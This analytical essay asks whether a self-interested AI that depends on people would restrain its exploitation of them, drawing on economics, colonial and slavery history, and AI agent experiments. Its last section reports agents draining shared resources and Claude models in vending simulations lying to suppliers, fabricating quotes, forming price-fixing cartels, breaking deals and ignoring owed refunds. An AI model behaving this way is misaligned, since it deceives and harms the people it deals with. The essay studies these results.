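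Even Lee's estimate of fifty million workers would be only about 0.6 per cent of the world's eight billion people. If each worker relied on nine others to grow their food, teach their children and treat their illnesses, the total would still be 500 million, or about 6 per cent. The AI would gain nothing from what the other 94 per cent produced unless it could tax them, and it might gain more by taking their land and power stations.

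The number could be smaller still if the AI kept people only as a precaution. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous forum writer, imagines an AI that keeps some people as caretakers in case a solar flare disables its machines. He argues that it would keep as few as possible, since each extra person would use resources and make a revolt more likely. It would probably keep those few contented and control how many children they had. This would be sustainable exploitation, comfortable for the caretakers but of no benefit to other people.

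### Suppliers who undercut one another

The people an AI needs may have little bargaining power if others can do the same work. Mohseni proves this for a self-interested AI that can get something it needs from any of several identical groups. Each group names the payoff it wants in return, and the AI chooses the group that asks for the least.

Suppose zinc is worth 100 units to the AI, and either of two towns can supply all of it. Each town had 60 units before AI existed and would have 20 if it made no deal. If one town asks for 50, the other can win the contract by asking for 49, and they keep undercutting each other until both ask for 20. Each town then ends up with 20 units whether or not it wins the contract, a third of what it had before AI. The AI keeps 80 units, even though it cannot do without the zinc.

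If the second town would have 35 units without a deal, the first can charge up to 35, still well below 60, because the second won't accept less. To get more, the towns would have to stop competing. If they formed a single union and refused to sell separately, they could ask for almost 100.

The result also requires that one group can meet the AI's whole demand. If each town could produce only half of the zinc, the AI would need both, and neither would have to undercut the other. People might therefore be in a good position to bargain during fast growth, when AIs wanted more workers than they could find. Mehta and Deshkumar found the opposite situation on RentAHuman, where the median listing had 29 applications.

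Skilled workers are harder to replace, but AI may learn their skills. At present, engineers at a chip plant know things that the AI does not, and nobody else can quickly take their places. Once the AI has learned what they know, it could give instructions through an earpiece to anyone with steady hands. It would still need people in the plant, but not those particular engineers. Workers could therefore lose most of their bargaining power years before robots replace them.

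Mohseni gives an example in which a few people do well for much longer than everyone else. An elite of 5 per cent of the population controls the computing that the AI depends on. Even if the AI has no goodwill towards them, the elite stay above their pre-AI baseline until the AI is 92 per cent independent. The other 95 per cent need the AI to care about them much sooner. When the AI is only half independent, its alignment must already be 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 to keep them above their baseline.

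This gap comes from two assumptions. Mohseni gives the elite a bargaining power of 0.35 and the majority a combined 0.15, so each member of the elite has about 44 times as much as each member of the majority. He also assumes that if bargaining failed, the elite would lose 20 per cent of its pre-AI welfare and the majority 80 per cent. When he gives the majority the elite's bargaining power and losses, it needs no alignment at the halfway point. The example therefore shows only how unequal the results could be.

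It also complicates proposals to keep AI safe by controlling chips and data centres. The companies or governments that held this control would have leverage over AI, and everyone else would depend on how they used it. They might demand good terms for the whole population, as a union of engineers could by refusing to work until the AI fed their neighbours, but they might equally accept a generous offer for themselves.

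### Workers and citizens

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which Mohseni cites, the economist Pascual Restrepo concludes that when AI can do every task, workers earn only as much as the computing needed to do their jobs would cost. If an AI can do an hour's bookkeeping with $3 of computing, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $3 an hour.

Wages at that level need not be low. If computing were scarce and had very valuable uses, the same amount of it might cost $300 instead of $3, and comparative advantage could then keep people in well-paid work. But the price of computing depends on what AIs can do with their chips, and nothing ensures that a wage at that level will cover a worker's food and rent.

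People without jobs may not be able to rely on their governments to look after them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. As AI takes over that work, the paper argues, institutions will have less need to keep people satisfied.

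Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue by taxing what people earn from work. A general strike that halved those earnings would cost it 40 per cent of its revenue, so it has good reason to listen to the strikers. If automation reduced the share that comes from workers to 5 per cent, the same strike would cost it only 2.5 per cent. A country with large oil revenues is already in a similar position. Mohseni, citing 2001 research by the political scientist Michael Ross on whether oil hinders democracy, writes that states tend to be less accountable when they depend little on their citizens' taxes.

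Even if AI remains an obedient tool with no goals of its own, the people who control it can do without everyone else's labour in the same way. Voters could still protect themselves through elections and courts, but they could no longer withhold much that the state needed.

### Whether new tasks keep appearing

Earlier machines also replaced workers, and people found new kinds of work. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Restrepo and the economist Daron Acemoglu studied an economy in which automation takes over some of people's tasks while new ones appear. If new tasks keep appearing, AI may never stop needing people, as Mohseni accepts. Restrepo's later conclusion about wages assumes that AI can do every task, including the new ones.

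New tasks offer people more protection the longer people can keep them. Suppose that each year's new tasks account for 2 per cent of what AI needs done. If AI takes five years to learn each task, people will always be doing about 10 per cent of the work. If it takes six months, they will be doing about 1 per cent. With a 1 per cent share, a few people might be very well paid, but humanity as a whole would have little to bargain with.

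Some work may stay with people because other people prefer it that way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks that people's care for one another gives them a lasting advantage over AI. Patients may still want human nurses even if machines can do everything a nurse does. That preference would protect nurses' jobs as long as patients had money to pay them, but it would give nurses no bargaining power with an AI that didn't share it. A nurses' strike wouldn't hurt a self-interested AI unless the nurses were looking after people it needed.

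## How human rulers, owners and harvesters behaved

Olson based his theory on a Chinese warlord, Thompson compares a superintelligence to a slave-owner, and Clark wrote about whales. If their theories are right, powerful people should take less when they care about the future, when they expect to stay in power, and when what they use up is expensive to replace.

### Rebels who taxed, then raided

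In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, the state lost control of much of the countryside in the 1990s, and armed groups have run many villages since. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) reconstructs who controlled 239 villages and the 411 mining sites around them in each year from 1995. Its ten surveyors had to rely on villagers' memories, so they spent a week in each village and checked household interviews against the accounts of local elders.

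Two jumps in world prices led armed groups to settle where they could collect taxes. In 2000 Sony announced the PlayStation 2, whose electronics used the mineral coltan, and the price of coltan rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Coltan is hard to hide because porters carry it out of the mines in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, so armed groups settled at the mines, protected the miners and taxed each load. A miner can easily hide a day's gold, so when gold became expensive after 2006, the groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived, sold work permits and taxed the food markets.

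The coltan boom also led groups to fight over who would collect taxes. The share of coltan districts that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points in gold districts. In villages near coltan mines, groups governed less as the price rose, dismantling their tax offices and courts, presumably because they now collected more from a roadblock than from the villagers.

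Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare with an index of cattle purchases, weddings and people moving in. The index was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia and 0.32 higher under Congolese army units running private rackets. Households gained nothing under groups that served foreign interests. To test whether the armed groups caused these differences, he used a peace agreement that made many of them leave. With this method, the estimated gain from militias was 0.71 standard deviations, and the foreign groups still brought no reliable benefit.

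His explanation is that militias and army units gave some weight to people's welfare as well as to their own takings. Ethnic ties can't be the whole reason, since the gains came mainly from regional militias, in which only 29 per cent of members shared the village chief's ethnicity. The groups that most resembled Olson's purely self-interested bandit left people no better off.

This study cannot separate the effect of a bandit's time horizon from that of the size of his tax base. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024), in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, come closer by following one of those foreign groups, the FDLR. It grew out of the forces that carried out the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, had few ties to the Congolese, and had a reputation for exceptional brutality. Yet in the chiefdom of Basile, which it controlled almost entirely, it taxed people and mostly left them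 alone. In *On the Ends of the State*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021) recorded no FDLR attacks aimed at pillage there in 2007 or 2008. The FDLR also held courts in nearly every village.

In March 2009, 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers began to drive the FDLR out. They succeeded, but the army could not guard every village, and the rebels regrouped in a nearby forest. They could no longer collect taxes, so they came back at night to steal food and cattle, often kidnapping villagers to carry the loot. In the villages they had once taxed, the yearly chance of kidnapping rose by 24 percentage points, of plunder by 10 and of rape by 18. These increases lasted four to five years. The average village's yearly tax fell from $17,902 to $10,620, which villagers now paid informally to state officers.

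Revenge does not explain the raids well. Henn and colleagues found that the rebels avoided villages where the army was based and used informants to learn who had something worth stealing. FDLR units elsewhere did not start raiding more. One fighter told the researchers that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it", which is a version of Olson's theory.

The evidence for Olson's theory is strong here, although it comes from only about 18 villages. The army's operation shortened the rebels' time horizon, but it also took away their income, and hungry men may steal food even if they plan far ahead. Still, before 2009 the same men chose to tax when they were free to plunder.

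The Congolese state had also tried negotiation. Under the Sun City peace agreement in the early 2000s, it took over villages from armed groups without any rise in violence there. But commanders who joined the army kept their own networks inside it, and people formed new armed groups after seeing what rebellion could gain them. Both policies suggest risks in trying to weaken an AI that already taxes people. Removing its future income but not its power could leave people worse off, and negotiating a deal with it could encourage other AIs to start taxing people too.

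### The owner's interest in the people he owned

The claim that an owner's interest protects the people he owns has a long history in law. In 1669 the Virginia assembly declared that a master committed no felony if a slave who resisted him died under punishment, because nobody could be presumed to destroy his own property on purpose. Defenders of Caribbean slavery made the same argument to the British Parliament a century later. In *State v. Mann* (1829), the North Carolina judge Thomas Ruffin said that the owner's private interest helped protect enslaved people from cruelty.

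The facts of Ruffin's case fit that argument poorly. John Mann had shot and wounded a woman named Lydia as she ran from a beating. He did not own her but had hired her for a year, so her owner would bear any loss in her value after that. The court nevertheless gave Mann the same authority over her as an owner and overturned his conviction.

Even a permanent owner might find it cheaper to work people to death. John Newton, a former slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist, reported such a calculation in *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade* (1788). A planter in Antigua had told him in 1751 that planters there had compared giving slaves moderate work and enough food to reach old age with wearing them out and buying new ones. He said they had decided that the second was cheaper, and that on several estates few slaves lived more than nine years.

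This is one man's memory of a conversation 37 years earlier, but the population figures fit it. Sheridan (1983) used import and census records to roughly estimate how fast Jamaica's enslaved population would have shrunk without new arrivals.

| Period | Yearly decrease without new arrivals |
|---|---|
| 1701–1725 | 3.6% |
| 1726–1750 | 3.5% |
| 1751–1775 | 2.7% |
| 1776–1800 | 2.0% |

At the first of these rates, an estate with 100 workers had to buy three or four people every year to stay the same size. Sheridan attributes part of the later improvement to better food, clothing and other living conditions. The price of captives also rose during the century, which would have given owners more reason to keep people alive.

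Suppose, using invented numbers, that an owner spends 3 units a year for 14 years to raise an enslaved child until the child can do an adult's work. The total is 42 units, but an owner who could earn 6 per cent elsewhere would count it as about 63. If traders sell adults for 50, he buys. If the price rises above 63, or the ships stop coming, he has a financial reason to keep mothers and infants alive. An owner who ignored interest would already have that reason at a price of 50. Impatience and cheap replacements therefore both weaken the financial case for raising children.

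Enslaved populations did not always shrink, and Virginia's grew. *A Tale of Two Plantations*, which compares slave life in Virginia and Jamaica, reports that traders had brought about 101,000 Africans to Virginia by 1778, when the state banned further imports. By 1807 Virginia had 380,000 enslaved people. Jamaica had 355,000, although traders had brought far more Africans there.

Virginia's owners already had as many Africans as they wanted when they imposed the ban, so it doesn't explain the difference. Tobacco was less deadly work than sugar, and Virginia's climate was healthier. Natural increase did not mean kind treatment. Virginia's owners sold many of the people born on their estates to cotton planters further south, often separating children from their parents. Owners could serve their interest in the number of people they owned while breaking up families.

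Britain closed its slave trade in 1807, which should have been a good test of the argument from interest. Caribbean owners could no longer buy people from the ships, so they had a strong reason to keep alive the people they already held. Yet according to the historian Higman, the enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell from 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834, or about 0.6 per cent a year.

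The fall in population doesn't necessarily count against the argument, because ageing can explain it. Many people whom traders had brought from Africa before 1807 were growing old and dying, and no young adults arrived to replace them. Jamaica's slave registers suggest that people born on the island had enough children to replace themselves. The proportion of enslaved women in the British Caribbean who had no children also fell, from about half in the mid-eighteenth century to at most a third by emancipation.

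It is less clear whether owners treated people better, because little direct evidence survives about workloads, food or punishment. The Economic History Society's *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* describes two views. One is that owners improved conditions because they now needed births to exceed deaths. The other is that few owners improved conditions much, because falling sugar prices squeezed their profits and they expected Parliament to end slavery soon. In the second view, emancipation is a deadline, like the end of the lease in Clark's model.

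Over half of Jamaica's enslaved people belonged to owners who lived elsewhere. A manager who expected to move on in a few years gained more from this year's sugar than from a child who would start work only after he had left. The owner's long-term interest could therefore protect enslaved people only to the extent that he could make his manager act on it.

### Two long leases in the rubber forest

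Secure tenure was not enough to make the rubber companies of the Congo Free State show restraint. The Free State was the personal colony of King Leopold II of Belgium from 1885 to 1908. In 1892 he gave two companies the sole right to collect rubber in large areas of the north, Abir for 30 years and Anversoise for 50. By 1905 they had nearly exhausted the rubber, and in 1906 they left.

According to Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), the companies counted the men in each village and required each man to deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. Around one post, men spent roughly ten days out of every fourteen meeting this quota, which left little time to grow food. Company guards held families hostage, whipped men who fell short, and killed people. To stop soldiers wasting ammunition, officers demanded a severed human hand for every bullet.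 When villages around a single post missed their quotas in July 1902, the company imprisoned 44 of their chiefs.

The companies depended completely on these people, because nobody else would search the forest for vines, but they needed them only while the vines lasted. Congo's rubber came mostly from a delicate vine that collectors easily damaged and that recovered slowly. Plantations in other countries would also soon produce rubber more cheaply. A falling price can make even a patient owner with a fifty-year lease harvest as quickly as one who is about to leave. If an owner expected the price to fall by two-thirds in ten years and could earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, a kilogram left in the forest until then would be worth only about a fifth as much as a kilogram sold today.

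The men who enforced the quotas thought even less about the long term, because no one at a rubber post gained by leaving a village able to feed itself. The companies paid European agents according to how much rubber they delivered, and recruited most guards from other regions so that the guards would be willing to use violence.

Lowes and Montero also measured the lasting damage. Officials had drawn the concession borders along river basins before Europeans knew much about the interior, so villages on either side had been similar. The researchers compared people living near those borders in surveys from 2007 and 2014, a century after the companies had left. Those just inside the former concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling and were 26 per cent less wealthy than those just outside. Women and children there were also shorter for their age.

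The damage lasted after the rubber trade ended, partly because the companies had replaced or killed chiefs who would not cooperate and favoured families who would. Village chiefs in the former concessions are now 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they provide fewer public services. People there trust one another more and share more, which Lowes and Montero interpret as a way of coping without good leaders.

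The comparison shows how the concessions harmed people, but it can't show how much of the violence came from impatience, the approaching competition or how the concessions paid their agents. It also shows that exploitation can reduce what people produce long after the exploiter has gone. A self-interested agent that no longer needs them has no reason to consider that loss.

### Whales and the race to catch them

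Clark used the blue whale to show that an owner might profit by exterminating a species, but no one owned the blue whales of the Southern Ocean. Whaling companies from several countries hunted them through most of the twentieth century. Trevor Branch and colleagues estimated in *Evidence for Increases in Antarctic Blue Whales Based on Bayesian Modelling* (2004) that their numbers fell from 239,000 to a low of about 360 in 1973.

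The whaling countries saw the danger and agreed on limits after the Second World War. The International Whaling Commission set a yearly quota in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale counted as two fin whales or six sei whales. For years all the fleets shared a single quota, and the season closed when they reached it. Each company therefore raced to kill as many whales as possible before the others used up the quota. Blue whales carried the most oil, so crews preferred them even when the species was close to extinction.

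Shared access easily explains this behaviour, but heavy discounting might have produced a similar result. Considering what a single owner would have done helps separate the two explanations. Branch and colleagues estimated that the surviving whales were increasing by about 7.3 per cent a year. By Clark's simplest rule, an owner who could earn 5 per cent elsewhere would have stopped hunting at about 38,000 whales, and rising search costs would have made him stop sooner. On these figures, shared access caused most of the depletion.

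However, the growth rate is very uncertain, with an estimated range of 1.4 to 11.6 per cent. At 1.4 per cent, an owner who could earn 5 per cent elsewhere would have killed every whale he could catch at a profit. Discounting therefore remains a possible explanation, though Allen and Keay's study of the bowhead points towards shared access.

Rising costs protected blue whales less than they would have if whalers had hunted no other species. By the 1950s blue whales were too rare to pay for a voyage, but fin whales were still common enough, and a crew hunting them could kill any blue whale it met at almost no extra cost. Similarly, an AI that was already taking resources from a small community's neighbours could rob that community too, even if it would not have been worth robbing on its own.

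Cheating weakened the limits further. Soviet records that came to light in the 1990s showed that the country's fleets had killed roughly 180,000 more whales than they reported. Fleet managers had to meet production targets, and as a result much of the killing served no owner's interests, either short-term or long-term.

### Horses after the tractor

American farmers had far more secure control over their horses than whalers had over whales. A farmer owned his animals outright, paid for their feed and lost money if they died. Many farmers expected to hand the farm to a son. As long as horses did the ploughing and hauling, farmers kept them fed and fit for work out of self-interest, much as Butler had observed in England.

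Owners' self-interest did not protect horses and mules once machines could do their work. The United States had about 26 million of them in the late 1910s and about 3 million in 1960. Farmers bred fewer, and slaughterhouses took many of the rest. At the peak, feeding horses and mules used roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. Farmers with tractors could use that land to grow crops to sell.

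Patience probably sped up the switch from horses to tractors. Suppose a tractor costs 1,000 units and saves 100 a year for 15 years. For a patient farmer with a discount rate of 5 per cent, the savings are worth about 1,038 units today, so he buys it. For a less patient farmer with a rate of 10 per cent, they are worth about 761, so he keeps his horses. The patient farmer takes better care of his horses while he needs them, but he also invests sooner in replacing them. The same would be true of a patient AI deciding whether to build repair robots.

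Horses never had wages to bargain over or land of their own, so people may fare better than horses did. The decline of horses was also slow, taking about forty years, because early tractors were poor at many jobs and farmers replaced horses one task at a time.

The horse population later recovered to between six and seven million, but few of these horses pull loads. People keep most of them for riding, racing and company, and pay for their feed because they like horses. A self-interested agent would have stopped keeping horses once tractors could do their work.

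### Restraint that lasted

The United Fruit Company is some of the better evidence that self-interest can limit exploitation. The company fought strikes and interfered in Central American politics for decades, but it left people on the large land concession it held in Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984 better off than their neighbours.

Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2021), in *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, compared households on either side of the concession's border, the method Lowes and Montero used in Congo. In 1973, households inside were 26 per cent less likely to be poor than those outside. Most of the gap closed over the next thirty years.

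Company documents suggest that the company built housing, hospitals and schools because managers had trouble keeping workers, who could leave for coffee farms and other employers. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten conclude that the benefit depended on workers being able to find work elsewhere. If leaving had been harder, the company might have made the region poorer.

Abir and Anversoise faced no such pressure. They used their village censuses to track people, and punished chiefs when men who had moved away failed to deliver rubber. The two histories therefore support Thompson's claim that people do better when they can leave, and also show how much a powerful employer may gain by stopping them.

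A secure ruler can also limit what he takes without facing competition. In 1712 the Kangxi emperor of China, who had reigned for half a century, permanently froze the number of people on whom each district owed head tax, so later population growth would bring in no more of that tax. This goes well beyond the restraint in Olson's model, in which a growing population would make a ruler richer.

The emperor had a stake in his dynasty's future, as the theory requires. But he also had reasons to keep taxes low that an AI might lack. Peasant rebels had brought down the previous dynasty in 1644, after years of famine and rising taxes. He also could not watch his tax collectors, who tended to keep part of what they took, so a higher tax might have angered his subjects without adding much to the treasury.

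### How an AI would differ from these people

All the human exploiters expected to die. Leopold was 57 when he granted the rubber concessions, his only son was dead, and he was on bad terms with his daughters. An AI with backups would not have this limit on its time. But Leopold's age probably mattered less than the coming fall in rubber prices, and the farmers' concern for their sons did not save their horses. Longer lives would have changed only some of these decisions.

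An AI might also control its agents better than human owners did. Jamaica's managers and Leopold's rubber agents did damage that a far-sighted owner might have wanted to prevent. If an AI's agents were copies of itself that shared its goal, they would have no separate interest in this year's harvest. This is a reason to expect restraint, but the same control would equally help an AI take exactly as much as people could bear.

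Human rulers needed allies, but a very capable AI might not. Leopold gave up the Congo Free State in 1908 after missionaries, journalists and foreign governments exposed abuses there. Caribbean planters relied on British troops to put down revolts, which gave Parliament power over them. The best protection for the people they exploited often came from someone stronger than the owner. An AI that no government could overrule would not face this check, and if machines did its policing, it would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire.

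Those outsiders also acted partly from sympathy. Most of the British people who signed petitions against slavery had nothing to gain from ending it, and many gave up sugar to support the cause. A self-interested AI would not feel human hatred, but it would also lack the sympathy that led people in Manchester to care about those enslaved in Jamaica.

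## What present AI agents do to those they rely on

Historians can usually tell whether a ruler or slave-owner was serving his own interests, but this is harder to tell with an AI agent. An agent that takes too much from a person or resource it depends on may only be playing a role, may not have noticed that it will need them again, or may have a task that ends too soon for restraint to benefit it. An experiment fairly tests the argument from dependence only if it rules out all three explanations, and few experiments do so.

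### A king who can take everything

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) comes closest to testing how AI agents treat those they rely on. Four copies of one language model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each agent takes some money every round, and whatever they leave doubles, up to the original $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool never recovers. An agent earns a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remains in the pool.

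In one version, the four agents are equals who choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In another, one of them is a "boss", who has the same limit but chooses after seeing what the others took. In a third, that agent is a "king", who can take everything the others leave.

A far-sighted king has a strong reason to hold back. Suppose the other three take $15 each, leaving $75. The king can earn $25 by taking all of it, but that empties the pool. If it takes only $15, it earns $20 and the pool recovers completely. By taking $15 for eleven rounds and emptying the pool in the twelfth, it would earn $245.

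Borah tested eleven models, playing each version five times. The table gives the results for six of them.

| Model | Runs in which equals kept the pool going | With a boss | With a king | Average rounds survived with a king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 3.8 |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
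| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 1.2 |

GPT-5 kept the pool going in every run where it played as an equal or a boss, but destroyed it in every run where it played as a king. Its four agents earned an average total of $185 in the runs with a king, compared with $925 as equals. Even a king who received all $185 would have done worse than the patient king in the example.

The models seem able to identify the more profitable strategy. In a separate test, Borah asked them to choose between taking as much as possible at once and a sustainable strategy that would earn more over several rounds. All six chose correctly at least 92 per cent of the time. Thompson expects a superintelligence to restrain itself because it can work out what it would lose by over-extracting. The models could do that calculation, but most of them didn't act on it as kings.

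The word "king" may have encouraged some models to act like tyrants, although Borah defined the role only by its powers and kept the instructions neutral. In the same role, GPT-4o held back until late in the game. Its kings took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last, much like the owner in Clark's model whose lease is about to end. The o3 kings that survived did the same.

Equals probably also took everything in the last round. If four equals take $60 between them for eleven rounds and all $120 in the twelfth, they earn $920, exactly what the Llama agents earned. An agent can therefore pass a twelve-round test of restraint while planning to take everything at the end.

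### Fishing villages

Borah took the roles and payoffs from a laboratory experiment with human players, but the twelve rounds and the doubling pool follow GovSim, an earlier simulation. Piatti, Jin and colleagues built it to study how language models share resources (*Cooperate or Collapse*, 2024). In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Every month for twelve months, they privately decide how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can fish again.

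The five agents can catch 50 tons a month in total, or 10 tons each, without shrinking the stock. If the other four keep to 10 tons, an agent that takes the remaining 60 tons in the first month gets nothing afterwards. An agent that takes 10 tons a month for eleven months and 60 in the last gets 170. But an agent gains from restraint only if the others also hold back, and the agents must choose their first catch before they have talked to each other.

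Most of the fifteen models that Piatti and colleagues tested did badly, and many used up the resource in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for the whole year in 53 per cent of runs, averaged over the lake task and two similar ones about a pasture and a polluted river.

These agents mostly failed to foresee the effects of overuse. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30 per cent of the time, and the models that did better sustained their resources for longer. Reminding agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount made it last four months longer on average. Preventing agents from talking to one another increased overuse by 22 per cent.

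Piatti and colleagues also gave groups of GPT-4o agents three months to learn to cooperate, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. These instructions made it close to a purely self-interested agent. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average agent's total catch roughly halved. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first but cut back after the others objected.

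Newer models soon did better at fishing. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake experiment and found that DeepSeek-V3 lasted all twelve months with almost the largest possible catch. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but lasted the full year when it received the reminder. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents could keep one GPT-4o-mini agent from overfishing, but three DeepSeek-V3 agents could restrain two GPT-4o-mini agents in only one of three runs.

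Curvo and colleagues then had the agents clear rubbish from a shared house before it became unlivable, instead of catching fish. The mathematics was the same, but most models that had failed at fishing, including GPT-4o-mini, now lasted the year. Some agents discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishing task. A model that fails at one task and succeeds at the other is not applying a fixed discount factor to future rewards, so neither result is a good guide to how patient it would be elsewhere.

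Better reasoning has not solved the problem either. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies agents that draw too much from a shared energy supply, cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice. In every version of Borah's games, the reasoning model o4-mini did worse than GPT-4o, and it could not reliably sustain the pool even when the agents were all equals.

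All these games make restraint unusually attractive, because the resource can double every round and agents can't invest what they take. By Clark's reasoning, only an owner who could earn more than 100 per cent a round elsewhere would want to use up such a resource at once. People rebuild their farms and power stations far more slowly, and an AI could put the steel in them to other uses. The games are therefore an easy test of restraint, and a model that passes might still take too much from people.

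### Too little for everyone

An AI short of energy might have to choose which people to keep supplying. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) studied a similar choice among AI agents. Five agents again share a lake, but each needs 7 units of fish a round to stay in the game. They can write laws as short programs and pass them by majority vote. These laws can cap catches, redistribute savings or expel a member.

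When fish were plentiful, 52.5 per cent of runs lasted twelve rounds without any agent starving. Letting the agents make laws raised this to 75 per cent, though the difference could be due to chance after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity declined until it could feed only four agents. No group avoided starvation without laws, and only 2.5 per cent did with them.

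Two changes each raised that figure to 27.5 per cent. The first let the agents reason at length before acting, and every group that succeeded did so by expelling members. The second gave the group a reserve of 100 units at the start, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The agents were much less inclined to sacrifice one another when they had resources to spare, which suggests that people would be safer with a well-supplied AI than with one struggling to keep running.

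The agents' willingness to expel someone depended heavily on how Rehm framed the question. They approved a law 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named who would be expelled at once, and 55 per cent when the same law would take effect later. Under the worst scarcity, 91 per cent accepted their own removal after reading a sentence about duty to the community, but only 2.5 per cent did after reading one about self-interest. The agents seem to adopt whatever attitude the instructions suggest rather than act on a settled interest in survival.

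Rules of procedure restrained the voting agents more than the harm of expulsion did. Support for expelling others fell by 10 percentage points when voters were told that an expelled agent would not survive, and by 28 points when they were told that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. This gives some support to Salib and Goldstein's hope that law can restrain AIs, though nobody knows whether a far more capable agent would follow such rules when it could gain by breaking them.

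The five agents don't supply one another with anything, so if they expel one, the rest lose only a voter. By contrast, an AI that stopped feeding chip engineers would also lose their work.

### Running a vending machine

Business simulations come closer to real dependence, because the agent needs suppliers to sell to it and customers to buy from it. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, designed the best-known one. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating by email. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. Its score is the money in its account at the end.

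Andon Labs assigns the agents the business, so they are playing a role. But an agent that cares only about profit is self-interested while it plays that role, wherever the goal came from.

Some of Anthropic's models were ruthless when they played a business simulation in 2026. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's Claude models, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. The supplier cut its prices by 40 per cent. Opus 4.6 had been buying from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. It also invented low quotes from other suppliers to bargain with.

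In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers, and sold chocolate bars at a high markup to competitors that badly needed stock.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, tested in June, planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In another business simulation, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then went ahead under the name of market stabilisation.

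The plan reverses the argument from dependence, because an AI that needs people could try to make them need it more. That would weaken people's bargaining position, even though the AI would still depend on them as much as before.

In a later contest, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed on a simulated San Francisco street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they could email one another under pseudonyms. The models paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15. Reece (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch, reports that the others agreed and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

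If three sellers share the customers equally at $2.15, each makes about 22 cents for every bottle sold on the street. A seller charging $2.14 could take all the customers and make 64 cents a bottle. A day of cheating therefore earns about as much as three days of cooperation, so over a year cheating is profitable only if the others are slow to respond. Sol's cheating also helped customers slightly, because the promise it broke was to overcharge them.

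Opus 5 kept its rivals from responding. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising TechCrunch's report, it abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and said nothing for a week, while both of Kimi K3's competitors charged low prices. Andon Labs counted eleven broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 also became a wholesaler without being asked, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It ignored customers it owed refunds but, unlike Opus 4.6, didn't falsely promise to pay them.

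### Whether bad treatment cost the agents anything

Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) calls a record for the competitive simulation. It invented supplier bids along the way, so dishonesty evidently didn't ruin it financially.

In an earlier result from April, however, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) takes this account from Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5. Distill Intelligence, which summarises Andon Labs' work, concludes that misconduct did not lead to better outcomes and says that the model that formed cartels in most runs underperformed.

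Neither comparison shows whether dishonesty increases earnings, because the models differ in much more than honesty. Opus 5 might have earned even more by treating suppliers well, and GPT-5.5 might have earned more by lying. A better experiment would run the same model many times, with and without permission to deceive, and compare the final balances.

The agents also earned far less than they could have. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* says that the top models in early 2026 earned a little over $7,000, against a human baseline of $63,000, partly because they negotiated badly and failed to vet suppliers. An agent that makes mistakes like these may lie out of habit, even when it would earn more by being honest.

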